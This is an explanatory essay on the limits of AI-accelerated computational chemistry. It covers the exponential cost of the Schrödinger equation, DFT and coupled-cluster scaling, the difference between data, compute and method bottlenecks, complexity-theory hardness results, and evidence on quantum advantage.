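# How far AI can speed up science: limits from missing data and from the hardness of the problems

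## The question, and the chemistry needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence may give science far more reasoning than human researchers can supply. Whether science would speed up in proportion is less clear, because research also needs measurements and computing time. Forecasters disagree about how much these needs would limit progress once good reasoning became abundant. Computational chemistry, which predicts the behaviour of matter by calculation, is a useful field for examining this disagreement. Its basic law has been known since the 1920s, and its practitioners closely track how much computing each calculation takes.

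A chemist who has drawn the crystal structure of a compound that nobody has made may want to know some of its properties before spending months in a laboratory. These include whether the compound is stable, how well it conducts heat, and what its band gap is (the range of energies its electrons cannot have, which determines what light it absorbs). A good answer could save a lot of time. Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society says a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from discovery to engineering use (quoted in Zhan, 2026, *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, a newspaper article on whether AI will replace materials scientists).

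In principle, chemists need no experiments, because they could calculate the results from the governing equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. According to an oral tradition recounted by Kohn (1999) in *Nobel Lecture*, the physicist Paul Dirac declared that chemistry was over because the equation contained all of it, but added that the equation was unfortunately far too complex to solve in almost all cases.

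### Why the exact solution grows exponentially

The electronic Schrödinger equation describes the electrons in a molecule or solid while the nuclei stay fixed. This approximation is usually good because nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly. The energy comes from the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei, their repulsion from one another, and the repulsion between the nuclei. Each solution consists of an energy and a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every arrangement of all the electrons. The solution with the lowest energy is the ground state. Repeating the calculation for many positions of the nuclei gives an energy landscape, in which the low points are stable structures and the passes between them govern how fast reactions go (Chan, 2024, *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*).

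Electrons repel each other, so the likely position of one depends on the positions of all the others. This makes the wavefunction hard to compute, because it has to cover every combination of positions. Without the repulsion, the chemist could solve for each electron separately.

Table salt shows how fast the combinations multiply. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid over the space around them, with 10 points along each of the three dimensions, each electron has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible positions. If the electrons did not interact, they could be described by 28 separate functions of 1,000 values each, or 28,000 numbers in total. Because they do interact, the wavefunction needs a value for every combination of positions, which comes to 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, values. For comparison, Kohn cites an estimate of about 10⁸⁰ baryons (protons, neutrons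 and similar particles) in the accessible universe.

Electrons are identical, and swapping two of them only flips the sign of the wavefunction, which cuts the number of values by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁹. More than 10⁵⁴ values remain, even for just two atoms on a grid too coarse to be of much use.

Kohn called this growth the "exponential wall". He roughly estimated that 100 electrons would need about 10¹⁵⁰ parameters, and warned that only the logarithm of such a figure should be taken seriously.

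Working chemists rarely use a plain grid. They choose a set of orbitals, which are standard shapes for the distribution of a single electron, and count the ways of placing the electrons in them. Each placement corresponds to a mathematical object called a determinant, and full configuration interaction combines all the determinants to get the exact answer for that set of orbitals. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest such calculation up to that time. It treated a single magnesium atom, with 12 electrons in 100 orbitals and about 10¹⁵ determinants, and ran on 192,000 processor cores for 8.6 hours. Two magnesium atoms with 100 orbitals each would give roughly 6 × 10³⁰ determinants, so doubling the system more than squares the count. In the 35 years before this record, the largest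 calculations had grown from billions of determinants to trillions.

All these counts apply to a wavefunction written out in full. The chemist may want only an energy, which is one number, and there might be a way to compute it with much less work. A known method's compute requirement is the amount of computation it needs. A problem's intrinsic hardness is the least computation that any method, known or unknown, needs to reach a stated accuracy. A known method may need far more than this minimum.

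### Approximations and what they cost

Most chemists get around the wall with density functional theory (DFT). In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Kohn showed that the ground-state energy depends only on the electron density, which is how much electron there is at each point in space. On the salt grid, the density has 1,000 values, however many electrons there are. A year later Kohn and Lu Sham turned this into a working procedure. They split the energy into parts that a computer can calculate easily and a remainder, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the complicated quantum effects electrons have on one another. (A functional is a rule that turns a whole function, here the density, into a number.) The program starts from a guessed density, solves for the corresponding orbitals, calculates a new density from them, and repeats until the density stops changing.

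The exact exchange-correlation functional has no practical formula, so every real DFT calculation uses an approximation to it. Hundreds of these approximations exist, according to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and users often need separate benchmark studies to choose among them. The usual target is chemical accuracy, an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of this size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. Luise and colleagues judge that current approximations miss the target too often across chemistry as a whole. Computer screening therefore sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

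Wavefunction methods can be more accurate, but they take more computation. Coupled cluster theory starts from the best single determinant and adds corrections for electrons that shift together in pairs and triples. Its most widely used version, CCSD(T), comes close to chemical accuracy when the electrons are not too strongly correlated, meaning that one determinant is a decent starting point. For harder cases, such as the iron-sulfur clusters in some enzymes, chemists can use the density matrix renormalization group, which stores the wavefunction as a chain of matrices. Larger matrices make the result more accurate but require more computation.

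Machine-learned potentials need relatively little computation. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes them as models fitted to energies and forces from quantum calculations, usually DFT. Once trained, such a model takes the positions of the atoms and returns energies and forces without solving for the electrons. Many of these models add up a contribution from each atom that depends mainly on its neighbourhood, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Relying on the neighbourhood makes long-range forces hard to capture, and Creed and colleagues list these forces among the field's open questions. The models also inherit the errors of the calculations they are fitted to. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, trained a family of models on about half a billion structures and report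 that they reduce hours of DFT to less than a second. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) describes simulations of 2.048 billion atoms on 1,024 graphics processors.

Chemists compare such methods by their scaling exponent. If a method's exponent is k, its computing time grows as Nᵏ, where N is the size of the system. Luise and colleagues give an exponent of 3 for DFT with the functionals that need less computation, and 4, 5 or more for functionals with wavefunction-like ingredients. *Derivative Informed Learning of Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (2026) gives an exponent of 7 for CCSD(T). The table shows what these exponents mean in practice.

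| Exponent | Typical method | Cost of doubling the system | Cost of a system ten times larger | Growth in system size from 1,000 times more computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine-learned potential | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 3 | DFT, cheaper functionals | 8 times | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 4 | DFT, some costlier functionals | 16 times | 10,000 times | 5.6 times |
| 7 | CCSD(T) | 128 times | 10 million times | 2.7 times |

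If a calculation takes an hour, the same calculation on a system twice the size takes 8 hours at exponent 3 and more than five days at exponent 7. Two methods with the same exponent can still differ greatly in speed on a given molecule. But exponential growth is far steeper than growth at any fixed exponent. In the salt example, a computer a thousand times larger has room for exactly one more electron.

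### Missing data, running cost and missing methods

A chemist may be unable to get a good prediction for quite different reasons. One is a data constraint, which means that a needed fact is missing. Suppose a colleague hands the chemist a lump of silicon and asks how well it conducts electricity. The answer depends heavily on traces of other elements, and nobody has measured which ones are in this lump. Reasoning about silicon in general can't supply that fact, so even an exact solution for pure silicon would not give this lump's conductivity.

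In drug design, chemists may know what to calculate and how to calculate it, but the calculation can take too long to run. A drug usually has to attach to a target protein, and according to Chan, DFT is usually accurate enough for the electronic energies involved. But the strength of the attachment also depends on how the protein and the surrounding water move. A standard calculation has to follow the atoms for about 100 billionths of a second, which takes roughly 10⁸ energy evaluations. The calculation would finish in about a day if each evaluation took around a millisecond, but it would take 190 years if each took a minute.

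The obstacle with the exchange-correlation functional is that a method is hard to find. Researchers have looked for a general-purpose functional with chemical accuracy for more than 60 years. No step-by-step recipe produces one, so *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026) presents the problem as a natural target for automated search. A better formula might take no more computation to run than the old ones, so the search mainly takes research effort.

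AI has begun to supply some of that effort. In *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation*, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2026) had AI agents propose new formulas while a separate program fitted the coefficients to training data and scored the results. After about 400 fits, the agents had produced several improved candidates. Of these, O159, a functional with 13 parameters, went on to full testing. On reactions held back from the search, its error was 11.7% lower than that of ωB97M-V, a leading human-designed functional. An older evolutionary search program, given about the same number of fits, did not improve on its starting formula.

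The obstacles can occur together. Luise and colleagues trained their own functional on about 400,000 highly accurate energy differences. Such data had been scarce because the wavefunction methods needed to generate them take so much computation. A rough way to tell the obstacles apart is to imagine a computer a thousand times larger. It would bring the drug calculation much closer to feasible and help produce training data, but it would not help identify the impurities in the lump of silicon.

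### What AI can do, and why the obstacle matters

As of late 2026, AI systems have solved several hard mathematical problems and can do much of the routine work of computational chemistry. In *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine*, Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026) counted 61 agent systems in the field by August, up from four at the end of 2024. An agent is an AI program that plans steps, runs software and acts on the results. Dral, Nawaz and Ullah's own first-generation system succeeded on 99.6% of single calculations but on only 45.6% of the tasks that demanded the most autonomy, and none of the 61 had run a whole research campaign. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) gave an agent full instructions for published calculations that normally require expert judgement. It reproduced them with an average error of about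 half a kilocalorie per mole, though it settled only 75% of the target cases within seven attempts. In *El Agente en acción* (2026), a team of agents set up the calculations in a search for longer-lived molecular qubits, which are molecules that can hold quantum information. Making new materials remains harder than proposing them. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a mid-2026 test by the startup Discovered Materials, seven models proposed more than 500 new materials by calculation, but only one came with a plausible recipe for making it.

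Forecasters care which obstacle limits a field because AI affects each one differently. Where a field lacks a good method, more reasoning addresses the problem directly. Where the method exists but takes too much computation, reasoning helps if it leads to a more efficient one, but AI can also increase the demand for computation. Dral and colleagues expect computation to become "more of a bottleneck than ever before", since agents launch more calculations than people do and also need computation for their own reasoning. Where data are missing, somebody has to build the instrument and wait for the experiment. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists both the need for data and intrinsic complexity among the factors that limit what intelligence can achieve.

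Forecasts also differ in what they expect to become faster. A speedup, the old time divided by the new time, can apply to a task, a project or a whole field. Zhan quotes a Northwestern University professor who says an alloy that once took perhaps 20 years to develop might now take six months to three years, a project speedup of roughly 7 to 40 times. The same article quotes Konstantin Novoselov, a Nobel laureate in physics, who has seen no major breakthrough from five or six years of intense work on AI for materials discovery. Both could be right, because the professor was describing a single project and Novoselov was describing the field.

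## Intrinsic hardness: what theory proves about chemistry

The amount of computation a known method uses is enough to solve a problem, but it may be more than necessary. CCSD(T) has a scaling exponent of 7, yet some undiscovered method might handle the same molecules with an exponent of 2. To rule that out, a theorist must prove a lower bound, a minimum amount of computation that every possible method needs. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies such bounds, has produced several theorems about electrons. *Position* (2026), a paper on the move to machine learning in quantum chemistry, cites them to argue that even error-corrected quantum computers will probably not solve the general electronic problem exactly. How far the theorems limit AI depends on which problems they cover.

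### Worst cases, typical cases and large polynomials

Complexity theorists study families of problems, such as computing the ground-state energy of a molecule to within a given error, where each molecule is one instance. They ask how the computing time of the best possible method grows with the size of the instance. If the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, it is polynomial, and they count the problem as efficiently solvable.

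A family of problems is hard in the worst case if no polynomial-time method solves every instance, so a few difficult instances are enough. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, because methods must also fail on typical instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Most classic hard problems are hard only in the worst case, according to *Towards Analyzing Formic Acid Using Classical and Quantum Methods* (2026). For chemistry, it isn't clear what "average" means, because there is no agreed distribution of molecules. Drug-like organic compounds could give a very different answer from exotic magnets.

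An algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which theorists call efficient, can also take far too long in practice. The running time of CCSDTQ, a form of coupled cluster that includes electrons shifting together in fours, grows as the tenth power of the molecule's size, as Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling*. If a CCSDTQ calculation takes an hour for one molecule, it would take about six weeks for a molecule twice the size and more than a million years for one ten times the size.

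The theorems about electrons involve a few complexity classes, which are sets of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a proof that the computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding it takes much longer. For example, a school timetable without clashes may be hard to find but is easy to check.

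QMA (Quantum Merlin Arthur) is the quantum version of NP. The proof is a quantum state, and a quantum computer checks it. For example, to support the claim that a system's ground-state energy is below some value, someone could supply the ground state, and a quantum computer could measure its energy. Preparing that state may be hard even for a quantum computer.

A problem is QMA-hard if a computer can translate every QMA problem into it in polynomial time. It is QMA-complete if it also belongs to QMA. A fast method for one QMA-complete problem would therefore solve all of QMA, which includes NP. Alexei Kitaev proved that finding the ground-state energy of a general quantum system is QMA-complete. This holds even if each interaction involves only two particles. The result applies to very accurate answers, whose error shrinks as a power of the system's size. *Near-Optimal Bounds on the Density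 of Low-Energy States of k-Local Hamiltonians* (2026) explains that if quantum computers cannot solve QMA-complete problems in polynomial time, they cannot reach that accuracy for every system in polynomial time either.

Nobody has proved that assumption, or that P differs from NP. Most theorists believe both, and *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) states that experts do not expect a general efficient algorithm for ground-state energies, classical or quantum, to exist. Such beliefs are sometimes wrong. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two narrower ones, the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses.

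### The universal functional

DFT can look like a way around these results. Hohenberg and Kohn's theorem turns the search for a ground-state energy E₀ into a search over electron densities ρ:

E₀ = the minimum over ρ of (V[ρ] + F[ρ])

V[ρ] is the energy of the electron density in the field of the nuclei and any other external field, and it is easy to compute. F[ρ] is the lowest possible sum of kinetic and repulsion energy for electrons with that density. F is the same for every molecule and solid, so physicists call it the universal functional. F includes the exchange-correlation functional. With a fast and accurate program for F, a chemist could hope to find any ground-state energy by searching over densities.

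Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, showed that such a program would be implausibly powerful. They started from a grid of quantum spins, which behave like tiny magnets, whose ground-state energy other theorists had already proved QMA-hard to find. Each pair of neighbouring spins can have its own kind and strength of coupling, and these couplings encode the problem. Schuch and Verstraete replaced each coupling with a short chain, in which an extra spin, held by a strong magnetic field, sits between the original two. The outer spins influence each other only through the middle one, and the field's direction helps set the effective coupling between them. After several rounds of replacement, all the couplings are identical and the magnetic fields encode the whole problem.

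The next step was to build this grid out of electrons. In the Hubbard model, electrons hop between the sites of a grid and repel each other when two share a site. If the repulsion is strong and there are as many electrons as sites, each site holds one electron, whose spin serves as one of the tiny magnets. Schuch and Verstraete showed that electrons with ordinary electrical repulsion reproduce this model in a suitably shaped field. In that field, about four numbers per site can describe the possible densities. An ordinary computer with a fast program for F could therefore search these densities in polynomial time, and so solve every problem in QMA.

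The theorem covers computing F to within an error that shrinks as an inverse power of the number of electrons. Its hard instances also require a separately chosen magnetic field at every site. A molecule in a flask has no such fields, and chemists can accept much larger errors. Schuch and Verstraete point out that a constant error is typically good enough and that DFT works well in practice.

For large systems, chemists don't even need to keep the error in the total energy constant. Chan argues that the error per atom is a more sensible measure, because a reaction changes only a small region and the errors elsewhere largely cancel between the reactants and the products. If the error per atom stays fixed, the total error grows with the system, whereas the theorem applies to calculations whose total error must shrink as the system grows. The theorem makes it very unlikely that a fast functional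 could be extremely accurate for all possible systems, but it does not rule out the usual goal of functional design, which is chemical accuracy for the reactions of ordinary molecules.

### Electrons in a fixed set of orbitals

That proof relied on magnetic fields, but a molecule's equation contains only electrical forces of a particular form, and theorists did not know whether a clever method could exploit that form to find ground states quickly. In *Intractability of Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis* (2022), O'Gorman and colleagues proved that the problem is still QMA-complete with only these forces, when the input specifies the number of electrons and a fixed set of orbitals for them to occupy. Their proof also uses the Hubbard model, but on an arbitrary network of sites instead of a square grid. They showed that electrons in a suitable set of orbitals closely imitate such a network,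 so the choice of orbitals encodes the hard problem.

This is much closer to what chemists do, since they also work with a fixed set of orbitals. But they usually use standard orbitals centred on the atoms, whereas the hard instances in the proof need specially designed ones. The hardness might therefore have come from the unusual orbitals rather than from the electrons.

Leimkuhler and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint of 24 September 2026 with a proof that the energy is QMA-hard to find even without a chosen set of orbitals, and even if every nucleus has a single unit of charge, as hydrogen's does. With the charges fixed, a hard problem has to be encoded mainly in the positions of the nuclei, and the proof allows any arrangement. Real nuclei move towards positions of low energy, so the hard arrangements may never occur in a laboratory. Leimkuhler and colleagues note that restricting the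 arrangement can change the difficulty.

### From families of problems to particular molecules

Each of these proofs needs something that can vary freely, such as magnetic fields, orbitals or nuclear positions, because otherwise the instances could not encode other problems. *Computational Complexity and Energy Landscapes of Coulomb Crystals* (2026) examines a case without that freedom, in which ions in a fixed trap repel each other and settle into a regular pattern. Only the number of ions varies, so a list of the lowest energy for each number would be enough to decide whether the energy is below any given value. The problem therefore cannot be NP-hard, in the usual sense, unless some complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. It could still be hard, because the argument would hold even if nobody could compute the list.

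Complexity classes describe how computing time grows over infinitely many instances, so they have no meaning for a single molecule. The molecule's ground-state energy is one number, and a program that already contains that number can print it at once. The hard part is finding the number, and complexity classes cannot be used to measure how much work that takes for caffeine or for a particular enzyme.

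The problem behind the Hartree-Fock method is hard in the worst case, yet chemists use the method routinely. The method looks for the single determinant with the lowest energy, a problem that Schuch and Verstraete proved is NP-complete. Their proof arranges the orbitals in pairs with one electron in each pair. Each electron's choice between two orbitals then acts like a magnet pointing up or down, and the problem becomes finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, a disordered magnet, which is known to be hard. In practice, chemists build a starting guess from the solutions for separate atoms, and Chan reports that this often leads quickly to a good solution. That solution may not have the lowest possible energy, but Chan adds that a large physical system could not reach its lowest state either if that state were so hard to find.

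A similar point applies to QMA-hardness. A molecule cooling in a laboratory is undergoing a quantum process that a large enough quantum computer could presumably simulate. If the molecule settles into its ground state quickly, the computer should find that state quickly too. In the cases that are too hard for quantum computers, real matter would probably also fail to reach its ground state, so a chemist predicting an experiment would not need to know that state. *Towards Analyzing Formic Acid Using Classical and Quantum Methods* offers the related intuition that natural systems reach very good approximations in the hard cases. This reasoning is less reassuring for users of ordinary computers, which may need exponential time to simulate a quantum process.

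Theorists can prove more encouraging results if they assume more about the molecule. Leimkuhler and colleagues studied weakly correlated molecules, which include most molecules at their resting shapes. They assumed that the energy gap between the ground state and the first excited state does not shrink as the molecule grows, and they made two milder assumptions about how the energy and the Hartree-Fock method behave. They designed a quantum algorithm that, under these assumptions, has guaranteed accuracy and a scaling exponent that approaches 4.8 in its best version. Their calculations on chains of up to 64 units of alanine, a building block of proteins, supported the assumption about the gap.

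Ordinary computers have no such guarantee, even for these molecules. Coupled cluster works well on them, but Leimkuhler and colleagues point out that nobody has proved how its error shrinks as the computation grows. It is therefore a heuristic, a method that works well in practice but has no guarantee for every case. However, the QMA theorems do not show that these molecules are hard.

Strongly correlated molecules are harder, and a good starting point matters a great deal. *Physically-Motivated Guiding States for Local Hamiltonians* (2025) explains that a quantum computer can estimate the ground-state energy in polynomial time if the input includes a starting point, called a "guiding state", that sufficiently resembles the true ground state. Chan conjectures that chemical ground states always have a starting point that an ordinary computer can store and work with. He notes that physicists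 have found simple model wavefunctions for the phases of matter observed so far, such as metals, magnets and superconductors.

On this view, the total cost of a calculation is

C = R × C(refinement)

where R is the number of starting points that the chemist must try, and C(refinement) is the cost of preparing one and improving its energy. For most molecules R is 1. For the iron-sulfur clusters of nitrogenase, including its much-studied FeMo-cofactor, chemists try many. In a spin glass, R could grow exponentially, so Chan conjectures that the search for a starting point is NP-hard in the worst case, which is still easier than QMA-hard. He presents these as a chemist's intuitions and not as theorems. If he is right, the worst quantum cases lie outside the chemistry that people currently study, but he warns that refining a good starting point could still cost too much.

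### The band-gap argument

Another argument for a limit comes from computational physics and doesn't use complexity classes. Suppose a physicist wants the band gap of any new crystal to within 1%, given only its structure and composition. Two available methods are the local density approximation (LDA) and GW. LDA, the simplest kind of DFT functional, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas. GW calculates how the other electrons rearrange when one electron enters or leaves the material, which takes longer but gives much better gaps.

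The table compares their computing times under two assumptions. The first is that LDA takes one minute on a 128-core machine for 100 valence electrons (the outer electrons that take part in bonding), a typical number for a simple oxide with about ten atoms in its repeating unit. The second is that the two methods' computing times differ only in the exponent.

| Valence electrons | LDA, exponent 3 | GW, exponent 4 |
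|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Even GW misses the target. LDA often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a comparison that van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev published in 2006, the fullest version of GW was far better, but it was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The argument then runs as follows:

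1. An exact solution of the Schrödinger equation takes exponentially growing computation, so physicists have to approximate.
2. The more accurate approximations have higher exponents and soon become too slow.
3. No known method guarantees an error below 1% for every material.
4. Mathematics sets some limit on the accuracy that any method can reach in a given time, and intelligence cannot change it.
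5. So nobody should assume that a very capable AI would find a good enough approximation.

Methods that write out the full wavefunction need work that grows exponentially with the size of the system. It doesn't follow that computing a band gap, which is a single number, needs exponential work. The QMA theorems support exponential growth for some artificial families of systems, and only if unproved assumptions about complexity classes hold.

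The exponents in the second premise belong to particular algorithms. Peitao Liu, Georg Kresse and colleagues published a version of GW with an exponent of 3 in 2016. If this version also took 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take about ten weeks for 1,000 electrons and 190 years for 10,000. Its real constant factor may differ, but the example shows how much of the 19,000 years comes from the choice of algorithm. Coupled cluster has also improved. According to Leimkuhler and colleagues, some versions use the fact that distant electrons influence each other only weakly to reduce the exponent from 7 to nearly 1, though this adds some error.

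The third premise is true of the methods in the comparison, but the table does not show why they fail. A perfect crystal repeats itself, so a DFT or GW calculation can work with one repeating unit. Diamond's smallest unit has two atoms and eight valence electrons. Even rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, has only 76 electrons in its unit, counting the inner ones. GW is already quick at these sizes, and running it on a faster computer would still give an 8% error for diamond. The physicist needs a better approximation. It may require more computation, but the immediate obstacle is finding one, and additional reasoning helps most directly with that.

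Computing time matters more for some other properties. To study an impurity in silicon, a physicist has to simulate a block large enough to keep the impurity away from its repeated copies. For a block of 216 atoms, which has 864 valence electrons, LDA would take about 11 hours and GW more than a year on the table's assumptions. Defects like this often determine how a semiconductor behaves, so an AI that could predict the band gaps of perfect crystals might still struggle with real devices.

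The third premise also requires a worst-case guarantee covering every material, so a method would fail if it got a single peculiar crystal wrong. A company screening materials for solar cells could use a method that was right for 95% of candidates, especially if it also flagged the doubtful ones.

The fourth premise is correct. For any fixed amount of computing, there is a limit to the accuracy that a program of a given length can guarantee. But nobody knows where that limit lies for band gaps. The smallest guaranteed error could be close to what GW achieves now or well below 0.1%. More computing can also improve the limit, so AI could improve the result either by finding a better method or by helping to build faster computers.

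The conclusion is a reasonable warning against assuming success, but both sides need to support their predictions. Someone who expects AI to predict band gaps to within 1% should give a reason beyond the AI's intelligence, such as a promising approximation or steady improvement on similar problems. Someone who says AI will fail needs a lower bound on the computation required for that task, and neither the table of computing requirements nor the QMA theorems provide one. The lack of a lower bound is only weak evidence that the task is easy, because theorists can rarely prove such bounds even for problems they firmly believe to be hard.

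### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a scientific software company, makes a broader argument in *Can AI Solve Science?*. He treats every natural process as a computation. Even someone who knows a system's rules must still work out what they lead to. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that the computations done by natural systems, people and AIs all have the same maximum sophistication. An AI therefore cannot always predict an outcome with less work than the system takes to reach it. Wolfram calls behaviour with no such shortcut computationally irreducible, and the only way to learn its result is to simulate it step by step.

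Wolfram trained a neural network to predict how a pattern 64 cells wide would continue in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change at each step according to a simple rule. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and it trained on 32 million examples. It did well where the behaviour was simple but usually got the details wrong where it was complicated. This is consistent with irreducibility but doesn't establish it, since a larger or different network might have found a shortcut. Wolfram notes that the error sometimes dropped suddenly during training and that he could not rule out further drops.

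Wolfram argues, however, that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that take limited effort to predict. Science has mostly concentrated on these, and he expects AI to help find more. He still concludes that AI will never solve all of science, because some questions will always fall outside the pockets.

Chemists have difficulty telling which questions those are. DFT turned out to be a useful shortcut, but a chemist in 1960 could not have inferred from the general principle that such a shortcut existed. The principle is also a broad thesis about nature rather than a theorem about molecules, so it cannot replace the missing lower bound.

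Irreducibility also doesn't determine how computing time depends on the system's size and the error the chemist can accept. In the drug-binding calculation, even if every energy evaluation were unavoidable, irreducibility would not determine how long each one must take, which decides whether the whole calculation takes a day or 190 years. Some of the evaluations may also be unnecessary, because the chemist wants the strength of the binding, which is an average over many arrangements of the atoms, and not the exact path of each atom. Chan notes that chemists already use sampling techniques that reduce the number of arrangements they need to calculate.

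## Hard chemical problems that yielded to better approximations

No one has proved how hard ordinary molecules are to compute, but chemists can measure how much more computation their methods need as a molecule grows or as they demand a smaller error. Their measurements so far suggest that most molecules are far easier than the theorists' worst cases. In January 2026 a group of chemists even estimated the energy of a model that researchers had long used as a target for future quantum computers.

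### Locality

A chemist can usually predict how an alcohol group at one end of a long molecule will react without knowing what is at the other end. This is an example of locality, which means that what happens at one place in a material depends mostly on what is nearby. Chan, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, argues that chemical reasoning works because of locality.

In principle, particles can be entangled over any distance, so that describing each one separately doesn't capture how they behave together. But in most matter, the quantum correlations between electrons weaken quickly with distance. Physicists expect them to shrink exponentially if there is an energy gap between the ground state and the first excited state. In metals and some magnets they shrink more slowly, as a power of the distance. Electrons also repel each other electrically over long distances, but in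 neutral matter the positive nuclei cancel most of this long-range effect.

The count of 10⁸⁴ values for table salt exaggerates the difficulty. A full wavefunction has room for every pattern of entanglement, including ones that tie each electron to all the others across a whole crystal, but the ground states of ordinary matter seem to contain very little entanglement. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) exploits this. The size of the matrices in its chain limits how much entanglement there can be between the two sides of any cut. For one-dimensional models with local interactions and an energy gap, physicists have proved that matrices of a fixed size are enough, however long the chain. That proof doesn't cover three-dimensional molecules, but the local versions of coupled cluster rely on a similar idea.

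Nobody has proved that the ground states of molecules are local in general, and short-ranged entanglement would not make every problem easy. In some magnets, the energy is lowest when neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. Three spins in a triangle can't all do this, so at least one pair must point the same way. On a large grid of triangles, the best arrangement in one corner can depend on the arrangement far away. The best overall arrangement may contain no entanglement and still take a very long search to find.

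### The classical heuristic cost conjecture

Chan's formula for the cost of a calculation, the number of starting points multiplied by the cost of refining one, keeps these two difficulties apart. His classical heuristic cost conjecture goes further and says how the second factor grows ("classical" here means "on an ordinary computer"):

C = R × poly(L) × poly(1/ε)

R is again the number of starting points, L is the size of the system, and ε is the error the chemist will accept. "Poly" means polynomial growth. If the conjecture holds, a chemist with a good starting point can always refine it in polynomial time, and any exponential growth comes from the search for that starting point.

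Chan checked the error term on small molecules by including increasingly large groups of electrons in coupled cluster calculations. For nitrogen and water at their normal bond lengths, the computation grew roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error took about four times the computation. When the two nitrogen atoms were almost twice their normal distance apart, the exponent rose to about 7, so halving the error took about 128 times the computation. An exponential curve fitted that case slightly better than a power law. But DMRG reduced the error about as efficiently for the stretched molecule as for the normal one, so the steeper scaling came from coupled cluster rather than from the molecule.

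Many researchers had expected quantum computers to find ground-state energies in polynomial time where ordinary computers need exponential time. For this to be true of chemistry in general, ordinary heuristics must scale badly and quantum computers must be able to easily prepare a good starting state. Lee, Lee and colleagues, including quantum computing researchers from Google and Amazon, tested both conditions in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) and found little support for either.

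A tensor network, which generalizes DMRG's chain of matrices, was run on ordinary computers for the Heisenberg model of a magnet. As the modeled cube grew from 27 sites to 1,000, the computing time per site and the relative error both stayed nearly constant. In the Hubbard model, the error fell as a power of the size of the tensors, even with the number of electrons that makes the model hardest. Local coupled cluster gave similarly steady results on chains of carbon atoms.

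Quantum computers also face a search problem, because they need a good starting point. The standard quantum algorithm measures the energy of a starting state, and its chance of landing on the ground state equals the weight of the ground state in that starting state. Lee and colleagues calculated this weight for clusters of iron and sulfur with two, four and eight metal atoms, using the best single determinant they could find. It fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms and was only about 10⁻⁷ for the largest cluster, so a quantum computer would have to repeat the measurement about ten million times. Another approach is to prepare the ground state of a simpler system and slowly transform it into the real one. For a simplified model of the smallest cluster, the time this took varied by a factor of about 100 million, depending on the simpler system. Knowledge that provides a good starting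 point for a quantum computer is likely to help an ordinary computer as well.

Lee and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found evidence for an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry. They did not rule out exponential speedups for particular molecules, or smaller speedups that would still be useful.

Their evidence has gaps. A curve measured over a limited range can't show what happens at much larger sizes. The Heisenberg and Hubbard models also leave out most of the electrons in a real material, and Chan had little data on systems where some electrons are strongly correlated while many others add small corrections. He calls his own reading of the evidence optimistic. The tested cases may also be easier than average, since chemists tend to publish on molecules their methods can handle.

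Locality alone does not guarantee that the conjecture holds either. Chan gives the example of a chemist who cuts a material into blocks, solves each one exactly and adds up the energies. The errors arise at the surfaces of the blocks, so a smaller error requires larger blocks, and the computation needed to solve a block exactly grows exponentially with its size. A heuristic has to make better use of locality than this, and nobody can prove that a suitable one exists for every material.

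### How the FeMo-cofactor became a test case

Nitrogenase is a bacterial enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which plants can use. The reaction takes place at the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster whose core has seven iron atoms, nine sulfur atoms, one molybdenum atom and one carbon atom. Each iron atom has four or five unpaired electrons, whose behaviour depends on the unpaired electrons of the other atoms.

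In 2017 Markus Reiher and colleagues proposed that a quantum computer could work out how the enzyme does this. They estimated how long it would need to find the ground-state energy of a 54-orbital model of the cofactor to chemical accuracy. This was perhaps the first concrete estimate of this kind for an interesting chemical problem, and many researchers later used the same cofactor to benchmark new quantum algorithms.

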